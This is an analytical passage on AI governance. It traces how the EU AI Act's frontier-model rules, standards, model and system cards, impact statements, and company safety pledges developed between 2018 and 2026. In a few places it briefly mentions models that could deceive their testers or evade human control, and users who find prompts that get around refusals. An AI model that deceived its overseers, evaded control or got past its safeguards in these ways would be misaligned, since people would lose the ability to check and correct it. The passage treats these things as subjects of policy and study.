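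Some of the group's work did not carry over into the 2021 proposal. The proposal replaced the group's definition of AI with the OECD's and left societal and environmental well-being, which had been one of the group's requirements, to voluntary codes. The guidelines also included a short passage that advised keeping longer-term concerns in view, with a footnote that mentioned superintelligence and transformative AI as examples many people thought unrealistic. Someone who accepted the bridging claim in 2019 would have welcomed that passage, but the proposal contained nothing like it.

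The Commission took its enforcement method from much older EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under these laws, a manufacturer decides what a product is for, checks it against the legal requirements, usually by following a recognised standard, and documents the result. National authorities inspect goods on the market. Similarly, under the 2021 proposal, a system that ranked job applicants or scored borrowers would be high-risk because of its intended purpose, and its provider would have to meet the requirements before selling it. *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, in the European criminal law journal eucrim, describes the proposal as carrying out the White Paper's aim of addressing the risks of using AI "in certain contexts".

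This works reasonably well for a credit score but not for a model that a customer can use to write poems, rank applicants or look for flaws in software. Such a model has no single intended purpose, and the 2021 proposal had no chapter for it. OpenAI had already released GPT-3, which could do many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for, ten months before the proposal. But most people still thought of AI as a set of separate applications, including the people who had advised the Commission since 2018.

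The Council's December 2022 version of the EU AI Act, which governments agreed on a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. Six months later, Parliament instead wrote separate duties for the companies that train the underlying models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for such models and in favour of codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a deal in a session from 6 to 8 December.

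Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, writes that generative AI "largely blindsided" EU policymakers who had been working on AI for years, and that they then adapted quickly. Their earlier work had not prepared them for the models that mattered most, but it had left them with an unfinished law that they could change.

### What the chapter on general-purpose models inherited

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes a note from the Council's presidency explaining the compromise to national delegations. Under the compromise, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also evaluate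 the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against cyber-attacks and report serious incidents.

Much of this resembles the rules for high-risk products. The 2021 proposal included both technical documentation and the reporting of serious incidents. The information for companies that build on a model is similar to what a component maker supplies to the maker of the finished machine. The Act also lets a provider show compliance by following a European standard, once one exists.

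The most important feature that the EU's frontier rules inherited from product law is probably the moment when the duties begin. Product law applies when a manufacturer puts something on the market, and so do the duties for general-purpose models. The legislators explain in the preamble that these duties should not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. This timing is sensible for lifts, because a lift that never leaves the factory endangers few people. But someone who worries about an AI system that can copy itself or attack computer networks may think it is most dangerous before release, while its developer is still testing it. California's legislators, who did not start from product law, required reports on the risks of using frontier models internally. The difference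 between the two laws suggests that the product-safety design affected what the EU's frontier rules cover, although not in a way that the people who made the bridging claim would have wanted.

Nothing like the threshold for systemic risk appears in the guidelines, the White Paper or the 2021 proposal. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. That is roughly 30 times the 3 × 10^23 or so used to train GPT-3. According to the Council's note, Parliament had initially wanted a lower figure and the Council had wanted 10^26. President Biden had used 10^26 in an executive order on AI a few weeks before the final talks, and the Council may have taken the figure from there. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based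 on factors such as its number of parameters, its training data and how many businesses use it.

A number like this can go out of date quickly. Suppose the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10^25 operations in 2023 would then need about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, and would no longer meet the threshold. The legislators expected this kind of change, and the Commission must adjust the threshold as methods and hardware improve.

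The AI Act's idea of systemic risk may come from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. That law requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess systemic risks, and gives the Commission the main responsibility for supervising them. The AI Act also imposes extra duties based on a measure of size, and a central body, the AI Office within the Commission, supervises the companies. The same institutions had finished negotiating the platform law the year before. These similarities don't prove that the AI Act borrowed from the platform law, but its chapter on frontier models resembles that law more than it resembles anything the expert group wrote.

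Tallberg and colleagues distinguish three ways officials can make new AI rules: reinterpreting an old rule, adding to it, or writing a new framework. They put the AI Act in the last group. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models is closer to an addition, though legislators added it before the framework was finished.

### The Code of Practice and the delay

The Act sets out the duties for general-purpose models briefly and leaves the details to a code of practice. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can sign the code to show that it complies with the Act, or show this another way.

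The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories have to write a framework that sets out in advance which levels of risk they would accept, and to test their models against it. They have to consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. The expert group's 2019 requirement for human oversight also concerned control, but it mainly meant that a person could step in when a particular system made a bad decision. The Code also covers models that might evade the people in charge of them. Its frameworks are much closer to the safety policies that frontier companies began publishing in 2023 than to the 2019 guidelines.

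The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The high-risk rules, which do descend from the 2019 guidelines, have been delayed. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), they were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by other safety laws. In 2026 legislators passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028,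 delays of 16 and 12 months. The same law gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide. By the autumn of 2026, the Commission could therefore enforce the chapter that negotiators put together in 2023, while the high-risk rules, in preparation since 2018, did not yet apply.

Schiff expected major changes to become harder once the Act was law. The legislators made some in less than two years, though postponing a duty may be easier than adding one. But they also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban also covers systems not designed for that purpose, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider has not taken reasonable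 precautions. The ban therefore doesn't depend only on the provider's intended purpose, the idea that had left general-purpose models out of the 2021 proposal. However, the same law ties the definition of a "safety component" more firmly to what the provider intends, so the legislators have kept the older idea while making exceptions to it.

The expert group's requirements pass three of the four checks: they are still in the Act, documents clearly link the two, and the Commission considered real alternatives, such as a voluntary labelling scheme and separate laws for each sector. The fourth check, whether the Act would have been different without the group, is harder to judge. The EU's data-protection law already gave people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, and any law modelled on product safety would have asked for documentation and accuracy. The group may have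 contributed the headings more than the substance. For the frontier chapter, the guidelines fail even the check on documents, because the chapter's wording and threshold came out of the 2023 negotiations.

The early work did contribute a law that was already under negotiation when ChatGPT was released. The frontier chapter became law about 20 months after that release. The full AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, even after three years of preparation. If the Commission had first proposed it on the day ChatGPT came out and legislators had moved at the same pace, it would have entered into force around the end of February 2026. By this rough estimate, having a bill already open saved about a year and a half. The real saving may have been smaller, because frightened legislators can work faster than usual. Still, the pattern is similar to that of nuclear inspections, where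 an existing agency probably affected the timing of the later system more than its requirements.

### Standards and Cihon's expectations

In January 2019, Cihon listed the drafts under way at SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee. They included draft 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, which ISO and IEC published in 2022. The committee's management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, followed in December 2023.

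The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, eleven months before ISO/IEC 42001, so it cannot have been based on the finished standard. But NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 text and the same committee's earlier standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and credited both. Congress had asked for the framework in a 2020 law, which also defined AI in terms very close to the OECD's. Companies use the framework voluntarily. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in 2024 without rewriting the original, and the framework stayed in place after President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025.

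The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC started later. They set up a joint AI committee in 2021, and in 2023 the Commission asked them to deliver standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025, a deadline they missed. They could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because it helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act concerns the risks that particular systems pose to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee therefore began writing its own quality management standard.

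This delay had legal consequences. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union says compliance was more burdensome than expected because standards were late and member states were slow to set up their own authorities. A company can in theory comply without a standard, but it would have to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means and hope that the authorities agree.

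Some of the difficulty was foreseeable. *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Hogan and colleagues, 2020) compared the OECD, EU and IEEE proposals as a basis for international standards, and pointed out that societies differ in how they rank rights and trade them off against one another. A committee of engineers can agree on how to measure a camera's error rate, but it has much less authority to decide how many wrongly rejected job applicants are acceptable, or how to weigh those rejections against the privacy of the people whose data would reduce them.

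Cihon expected SC 42 to matter more than IEEE in the long run, because governments and companies had more ways to enforce ISO and IEC standards. He seems to have been right. IEEE finished the two projects he thought most relevant to advanced AI, on transparency and fail-safe design, but the Code of Practice does not rely on either. Meanwhile, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, among others, have obtained certificates under ISO/IEC 42001. These certificates show that a company has a system for managing its AI, but not that a particular model is safe, much as ISO 14001 certificates did not show that a factory was clean.

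Cihon's hopes for a more unified set of rules have fared worse. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation, warned in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that national laws and even standards were diverging. Its members pay for every difference between countries, so they have reason to complain early, but Europe's decision to write its own standards is an example of this divergence. The trade agreement Cihon relied on may also have little effect here. He noted that scholars disagreed over whether it covers digital goods with no physical form. Frontier companies mostly sell access to models that run on the companies' own computers, which looks more like a service than a product.

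Five years after Cihon called for a concerted effort on standards for research safety, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still used his words to describe standards bodies as working on market efficiency and ethical concerns. It added that people who called for standards on frontier safety often left unclear what they meant by the term. The Code's chapter on safety and security comes closest to the enforced process standard that Cihon had in mind. It did take a concerted effort, but by legislators and experts working for the AI Office, and mostly outside the committees he had advised researchers to join. The duties behind the chapter also begin only when a company brings a model to market, so they don't cover research that never leads to a product.

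He was only partly right that standards bodies would give the AI community a head start. In 2019 he noted that OpenAI's charter left shared work on standards for later, when the company would publish less. By 2023 it was publishing less, and it set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with three other developers. Schiff counts such voluntary initiatives among the main sources of AI governance so far. If researchers had filled the half-empty committees in 2019, they might have produced better standards for high-risk systems sooner, and perhaps prevented the EU's delay. It is much less likely that a committee could have agreed on how to test frontier models before anyone knew what the models could do.

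ISO/IEC 42001 passes the first check because it is in force and works as intended. NIST cited the terminology standard, which satisfies the second, and governments and companies had other options throughout, which satisfies the third. On the fourth, it is hard to identify any duty of a frontier developer that would be different if SC 42 had never existed.

### Influence or convenience?

Later rules may share wording with earlier texts only because a drafter was in a hurry. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, writes that governments have often drawn on existing policy texts when responding to unexpected events, because this can be quicker than developing new ones. In that case, early authors would still have influence, but mostly over matters that nobody later cared enough to dispute.

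In 2023 the European Parliament replaced the Commission's definition of AI, which was already in the bill, with the OECD's. Keeping the Commission's text would have been easier, but legislators later gave convergence with other countries as a reason for the change. The same coordination effect makes a railway gauge hard to abandon, and it gets stronger as more governments adopt the definition. The definition could well last for decades, because it is little trouble for anyone to keep.

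The phrase "human-centric and trustworthy" is weaker evidence because no rule depends on it. It dates from the period of the expert group, and legislators used it in the opening paragraph of the AI Act. They repeated it in the opening paragraph of the Omnibus in 2026, while postponing the rules that the group had done most to inspire.

An unusual feature shared by two texts is better evidence of influence than an obvious demand such as human oversight. The phrase "real or virtual environments" is odd enough that several drafters probably did not come up with it independently. The least obvious feature of the EU's frontier chapter is that its duties depend on putting a model on the market, which suggests the influence of product-safety law. That law is decades older than the 2019 principles and was not written with AI in mind.

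The threshold of 10^25 operations is also unusual, and the 2019 principles contained no such measure. But researchers were already counting operations by then. In 2018 OpenAI published estimates of how much computation developers had used to train well-known models, and others kept extending such lists. When negotiators needed a way to pick out the most capable models in 2023, they could use a unit that researchers had been counting in for five years.

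## Did the research practices of 2018–2020 last?

Researchers kept counting training operations after 2018 because the counts were useful and took almost no effort. In the same years they took up practices that restrained them or gave them extra work, such as holding back a model or writing about the harm it could do. Whether those practices survived is a harder test of whether a research culture lasts, because researchers had some reason to drop them.

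### Staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has a model's weights can run it, alter it and pass it on. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. The title of a 2019 article in The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, illustrates the reputation GPT-2 had by then.

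OpenAI used the nine months to find out how people might misuse the model. Researchers at Cornell showed people news articles written with GPT-2, and 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A team at the Middlebury Institute further trained copies of GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, and showed that the copies could produce propaganda. AI21 Labs, a start-up, joined the developers who were holding back their larger text generators, and OpenAI published a template legal agreement so that organisations could share unreleased models.

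In November, OpenAI reported that readers had given text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI treated the small gain over the 774-million version as a reason to publish. In August, it had written that a usable detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI published the model anyway. It had not decided in advance which results would stop it from publishing.

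The delay did not keep models of that size out of circulation either. Two days after the August release, the Brown University graduates Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a full-size copy they had trained themselves. OpenAI kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. It is hard to know what they should have learned from it, because OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean either that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

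OpenAI also released GPT-3 in stages, starting in June 2020, but this time it kept the weights and sold access to the model on its own computers. Customers had to join a waiting list until November 2021. Keeping the weights gave OpenAI a product to sell and more control, since it could watch for abuse and cut off a customer, which nobody can do once the weights are public. Meta lost that control in early 2023, when it sent the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and somebody posted them online within about a week.

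Staged release has lasted in the sense that developers of closed models still often start with outside testers or a few customers and widen access later. But in 2019 the last stage was publishing the weights, and most leading models no longer reach that stage. Mahoney and Thelen would probably call this conversion, because companies now use the procedure to introduce products they never intend to publish. The practice also does poorly on the fourth check for persistence, because a company that sells access would have kept its weights private even if OpenAI had published GPT-2 all at once.

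More of the 2019 practice survived among developers that still publish weights. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking to see what a malicious user might achieve, much as the Middlebury team had done with propaganda. OpenAI then published both sizes of the model on the same day.

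### Openness after Reddel's forecast

Reddel's urn model predicted that AI research would drift towards complete openness. In January 2020, Reddel also estimated how open the field already was, rating it "high" for published science, the timing of releases and the range of people who received them, "low" for data, and "very low" for source code, in which Reddel included trained models.

Leading companies have since become less open about their science. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its work so openly in earlier years. Reddel had expected the criticism of OpenAI over GPT-2 to discourage this kind of secrecy. Researchers criticised the GPT-4 report, but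 OpenAI did not publish the missing details.

Trained models, by contrast, became more openly available. Meta released Llama 2 for wide use in July 2023, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on many reasoning tests. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models six months later.

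Six years is too short to refute a forecast about the very long run. But a general drift towards openness should already be visible, and instead some aspects of research have become more open and others less. Competition explains this pattern better than habit does. A company that is ahead gains by hiding its methods, while one that is behind can win users and developers by giving its model away. OpenAI changed its position on openness in both directions within three years as its rivals changed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early practices become locked in.

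Reddel was more accurate in claiming that nobody can take back what is already public. Even if developers stopped publishing new weights, anyone could still use the open-weight models already in circulation.

### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document in which developers explain what a model is for, how they tested it, how well it works for different groups of people and which uses they advise against. OpenAI based its card for GPT-2 on this proposal.

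Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers 32,111 model descriptions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and reports that most models with substantial downloads had cards. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) compared cards with the original proposal and found that developers on Hugging Face rarely wrote about ethical considerations, and that the most popular models had no fuller documentation than the others.

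Three years later the gap was still there. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face model cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and performance scores. Developers often mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations, but seldom in depth. The model card survived mainly as technical documentation, although Mitchell and Gebru had wanted developers to show whom a model might fail.

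At the leading companies, the model card grew into the system card, which covers a whole product, including its filters and other safeguards. OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and one of about 60 pages for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. Much of a recent system card is now about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or deceive the people testing it. These were worries of the long-term camp, added to a format designed by people concerned with present discrimination.

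Model cards, a documentation practice from 2019, partly support the bridging claim because they gave companies a familiar place to report frontier risks. But the practice was still voluntary, and companies sometimes skipped it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card and published a six-page one about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

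Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much companies disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced a score out of 100, with one point for each kind of information a developer makes public about a large general-purpose model. The points cover how the company built the model, what the model can do and how people use it. Companies scored between 12 and 54 in the first edition, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

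| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | original 100 | same 100 | revised 100 |
| Source of information | public documents | reports by companies | company reports for 7, researchers' searches for 6 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The 2025 scores are also not directly comparable with those from 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used stricter and partly new criteria and scored four companies for the first time. Those four averaged about 22. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for nearly half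 of the 17-point fall.

The rest probably includes a real decline. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had once shared. AI21 Labs, though still among the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not for its 2025 model. Meta dropped by 29 points and Mistral, a French developer, by 37. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic facts such as a model's size and architecture. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies approached in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with only 30% in 2025.

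The index also shows that a developer can publish a model's weights without being open in other ways. The five developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight others, but DeepSeek got 32 and Alibaba 26. People can download their models without learning what data went into them.

### Impact statements

In 2018 computer scientists led by Brent Hecht proposed that reviewers expect authors to discuss the harm their research could do. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society.

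NeurIPS was vague about whether the broader impact statement could affect acceptance. It told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of the statement, but that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analyzes 300 of these statements. Some authors described specific cases, such as the effect of their method on parole decisions. Others wrote that the impact depended on how people applied the work, and some listed only benefits. The paper also cites a survey of 50 researchers. Most of them had spent less than two hours on the statement, and many thought it was a burden.

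*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analyses all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and 10% of authors effectively declined to write one, usually by calling it "not applicable". The share was 25% in theoretical work and 2% in applied work. Authors used words meaning "positive" 4.6 times per statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude, since an author can use "negative" in a sentence that denies any harm, but the result matches what Nanayakkara and her colleagues found by reading.

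The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and covered misuse, bias and energy use. It was closer to a system card than to the other statements, which suggests that the requirement worked best for authors who already had reasons to think about the subject.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. It substituted a checklist of questions about responsible research, including one on negative effects on society. The checklist is still compulsory. Under its instructions, reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on AI exercise coaching, organisers will reject papers without it before review, and authors are asked to justify each answer in one or two sentences. NeurIPS (2025) told authors that they did not need a section on broader impacts, and in 2026 NeurIPS still had a code of ethics behind the checklist.

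Authors can satisfy these rules with very little thought. In *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, a statistics paper from November 2026, the researchers answered "No" when asked whether they had discussed both positive and negative impacts, explaining that they had briefly mentioned a benefit and had not addressed any harms. That may be reasonable for a statistical method, but the answer only describes what the paper contains, while the 2020 rule had asked authors to think about what effects it might have.

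Better evidence comes from EMNLP, a conference on language technology, which released the checklists of all its accepted papers in 2025. The organisers had based their form partly on the NeurIPS one. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* They judged that 53% of authors had dismissed the possible risks of their work, and that 44.9% of the justifications for answering "No" were empty, too brief or in bad faith. Answers contradicted one another in 6% of the checklists.

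This is hard to compare with the 2% of applied papers that declined in 2020, because the conferences differ and a single vague paragraph counted as an attempt in 2020. Still, language papers had some of the longest impact statements that year, and language models can do far more now. One would expect their authors to see more risks than before, but there is no sign of that in the figures. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, which might make answers longer without making them better. An earlier study they cite found that papers with more "Yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, so authors also have some reason to tick boxes.

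*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) reports that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, still encouraged authors in 2024 to describe how their own work might do harm. In 2020, researchers at Stanford made ethical review a condition of access to some research funding. Unlike a conference's request, which comes after the work is finished, this review takes place before the work starts, when a researcher can still change the plan.

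### Promises by companies

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

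OpenAI has never publicly invoked this clause. The company kept the right to decide which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were to building AGI, and to work out the details case by case, so outsiders can't easily say it has broken the promise. OpenAI did come to publish less, as the Charter predicted, and unlike the clause, that change suited a company with competitors.

A related promise to cap investors' profits fared worse. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the controlling non-profit. This was close to Dafoe's idea of agreeing to share enormous profits while they are still unlikely. In October 2025, when large profits looked much more likely and OpenAI needed far more money, it replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company. A fixed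 share pays the non-profit more than the caps would have if profits are moderate, but less if they are extreme, which is the case Dafoe had in mind.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came later, in September 2023, but it made the same kind of promise easier to check. Anthropic defined a series of safety levels for increasingly dangerous models and listed the safeguards each level required. It promised to pause if its models reached a level before the required safeguards were in place.

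Anthropic dropped that pledge in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published risk reports and plans for improving safety. Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks that wise, but it has given up a commitment that outsiders could have held it to.

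A serious argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one, but that argument was just as available in 2023. The promise had probably become harder to keep, as rivals caught up and strong safeguards proved difficult to build on time. The new condition also excludes a close race, the situation that worried Dafoe most. If open-weight models are only a few months behind, even the leader may never have a lead that it considers significant.

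The pledge lasted 29 months. That fits Dafoe's view that competition weakens commitments that require sacrifice. It is also evidence that a safety-minded culture within one company is not enough to protect them. Many of Anthropic's founders had been in the circles that wanted such commitments in 2018, yet they gave this one up.

### Pressure from staff

In the spring of 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew its contract. It also published principles that ruled out building weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

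The protest clearly changed what Google did, but it hardly affected the programme, because other contractors took over the work. In February 2025 Google removed the promise on weapons and surveillance from its principles. The promise had lasted more than six years after the protest, longer than Anthropic's pause pledge did, perhaps because Google lost little by keeping it until military AI became a large market.

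Staff have often had less success. In December 2020 Gebru, who had helped propose model cards, left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. More than 2,000 of her colleagues signed a protest, but she did not return. Google fired Mitchell two months later.

Staff pressure does not always favour caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The dispute was not simply about safety, since the board had accused him of not being candid with it. But many employees held shares they expected to sell soon at a high price, which suggests that the people best placed to restrain a company may have the most to lose if it slows down.

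In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, which asked companies not to punish staff who raise concerns about risks and to let them do so anonymously. A few weeks earlier, reporters had revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company, a practice OpenAI then abandoned. California's 2025 law on frontier models now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. A campaign about working conditions was more likely to lead to a law than one about a single contract, because legislators could protect staff without deciding how dangerous AI is.

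By July 2026, AI staff were also campaigning over the speed of development itself, with the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Google could drop the Maven contract on its own, but no company controls the pace of the whole industry. A company that slows down alone has to compete with rivals that haven't, and Anthropic cited its rivals to avoid that position. Staff can still make it harder for their employers to tell governments that everyone in the company is comfortable with the current speed.

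### Cost and enforcement

Competition explains why companies gave up the pause pledge and stopped publishing details of their training methods. It does not explain the decline of impact statements, which took an hour or two to write and revealed nothing to rivals. Those declined because nobody with power over the authors cared much what the statements said. Baum had noticed the same indifference among scientists applying to the National Science Foundation.

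Disclosure holds up better where somebody cares about it. In the 2025 index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for information about how they built their models. A bank that buys a model must satisfy its own auditors and can switch to another supplier. These companies may also have less to hide, since most are not competing to build the most capable model. On Hugging Face, popular models with little documentation gained downloads after researchers wrote detailed model cards for them, though the link was moderate.

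All five Frontier Model Forum members that Wan and colleagues scored landed in the middle of the index. The researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Reputation may therefore be enough to keep companies publishing system cards, but not to make them disclose anything that would help a competitor. A law that binds all of them makes disclosure less of a competitive disadvantage. The EU's documentation duties do this to some extent, although much of that information never reaches the public.

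## Do frontier risks need institutions of their own?

Disclosure duties need someone to enforce them, and a government can either give that job to an existing body or create a new one. This choice matters for the bridging claim because, if far more powerful systems need bodies with different powers, staff and members, an institution created in 2018 could last for decades and still be irrelevant to governing them.

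### The case for separate institutions

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that frontier models need rules of their own. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They used "frontier" for highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. With one step added at the end, their argument runs:

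1. A model can have dangerous abilities that its developer neither intended nor noticed.
2. Once many people can use a model, its developer cannot reliably prevent harmful use.
3. Powerful models spread quickly, including to people whom no regulator can reach.
4. So danger arises while companies build and release models, and regulators who watch only particular uses of AI, such as lending or medicine, will miss some of it.
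5. So governments need rules aimed at developers, and someone to set standards, collect information and enforce compliance.
6. A new body would do this better than an existing one.

Anderljung and colleagues argued for separate rules for frontier AI, but in a footnote they declined to choose between new and existing agencies, a choice they called very important. People often cite their reasons as a case for a frontier agency, but an existing agency can enforce new rules.

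A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Some researchers have doubted that these jumps are real. Models can have unexpected abilities even without such jumps, because people also find new abilities in models that are already on sale. For instance, users discovered that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step, and a model with a calculator and a search engine can do things it cannot do alone.

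Harmful use is hard to prevent partly because it can look like ordinary use. Skill at copywriting helps both a company drafting internal messages and a propagandist, and the developer usually can't see which one is asking. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding prompts that get around the refusals.

Training the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running them was vastly cheaper, so far more people could misuse a model than build one. Capabilities also spread to other developers. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had trained a better model, and researchers reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in about two years. These examples are not necessarily typical.

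The fourth step is the most persuasive. A banking regulator can check the model that a lender uses to score borrowers, but a criminal who uses the same model to write malicious software is not a lender and will not apply for a licence. For the worst risks, the paper considered requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps one to develop it. It cited two US precedents. People need a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft, and they must register to possess certain dangerous microbes and toxins. In both cases the government regulates research itself, which Cihon had thought the least likely subject for AI standards.

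They did not propose immediate licensing. In 2023, models on the market did not yet appear to them to pose severe risks to public safety, and they thought licensing those models might burden developers excessively. They also warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, and that regulators who know less than the companies may end up serving the companies' interests. That last danger is probably the best reason to add the sixth step. Specialists in frontier models are scarce, and one body that concentrates on the subject may recruit and keep them more easily than a dozen agencies with other duties. But a small body that hires from a handful of companies is easy for those companies to influence.

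### International bodies

If a model can help someone attack a power grid from abroad, a national regulator cannot protect its own country by supervising only domestic companies. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, added that governments may hold back from regulating for fear of falling behind. Several of the paper's authors, including Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind. They described four possible bodies, each with precedents outside AI:

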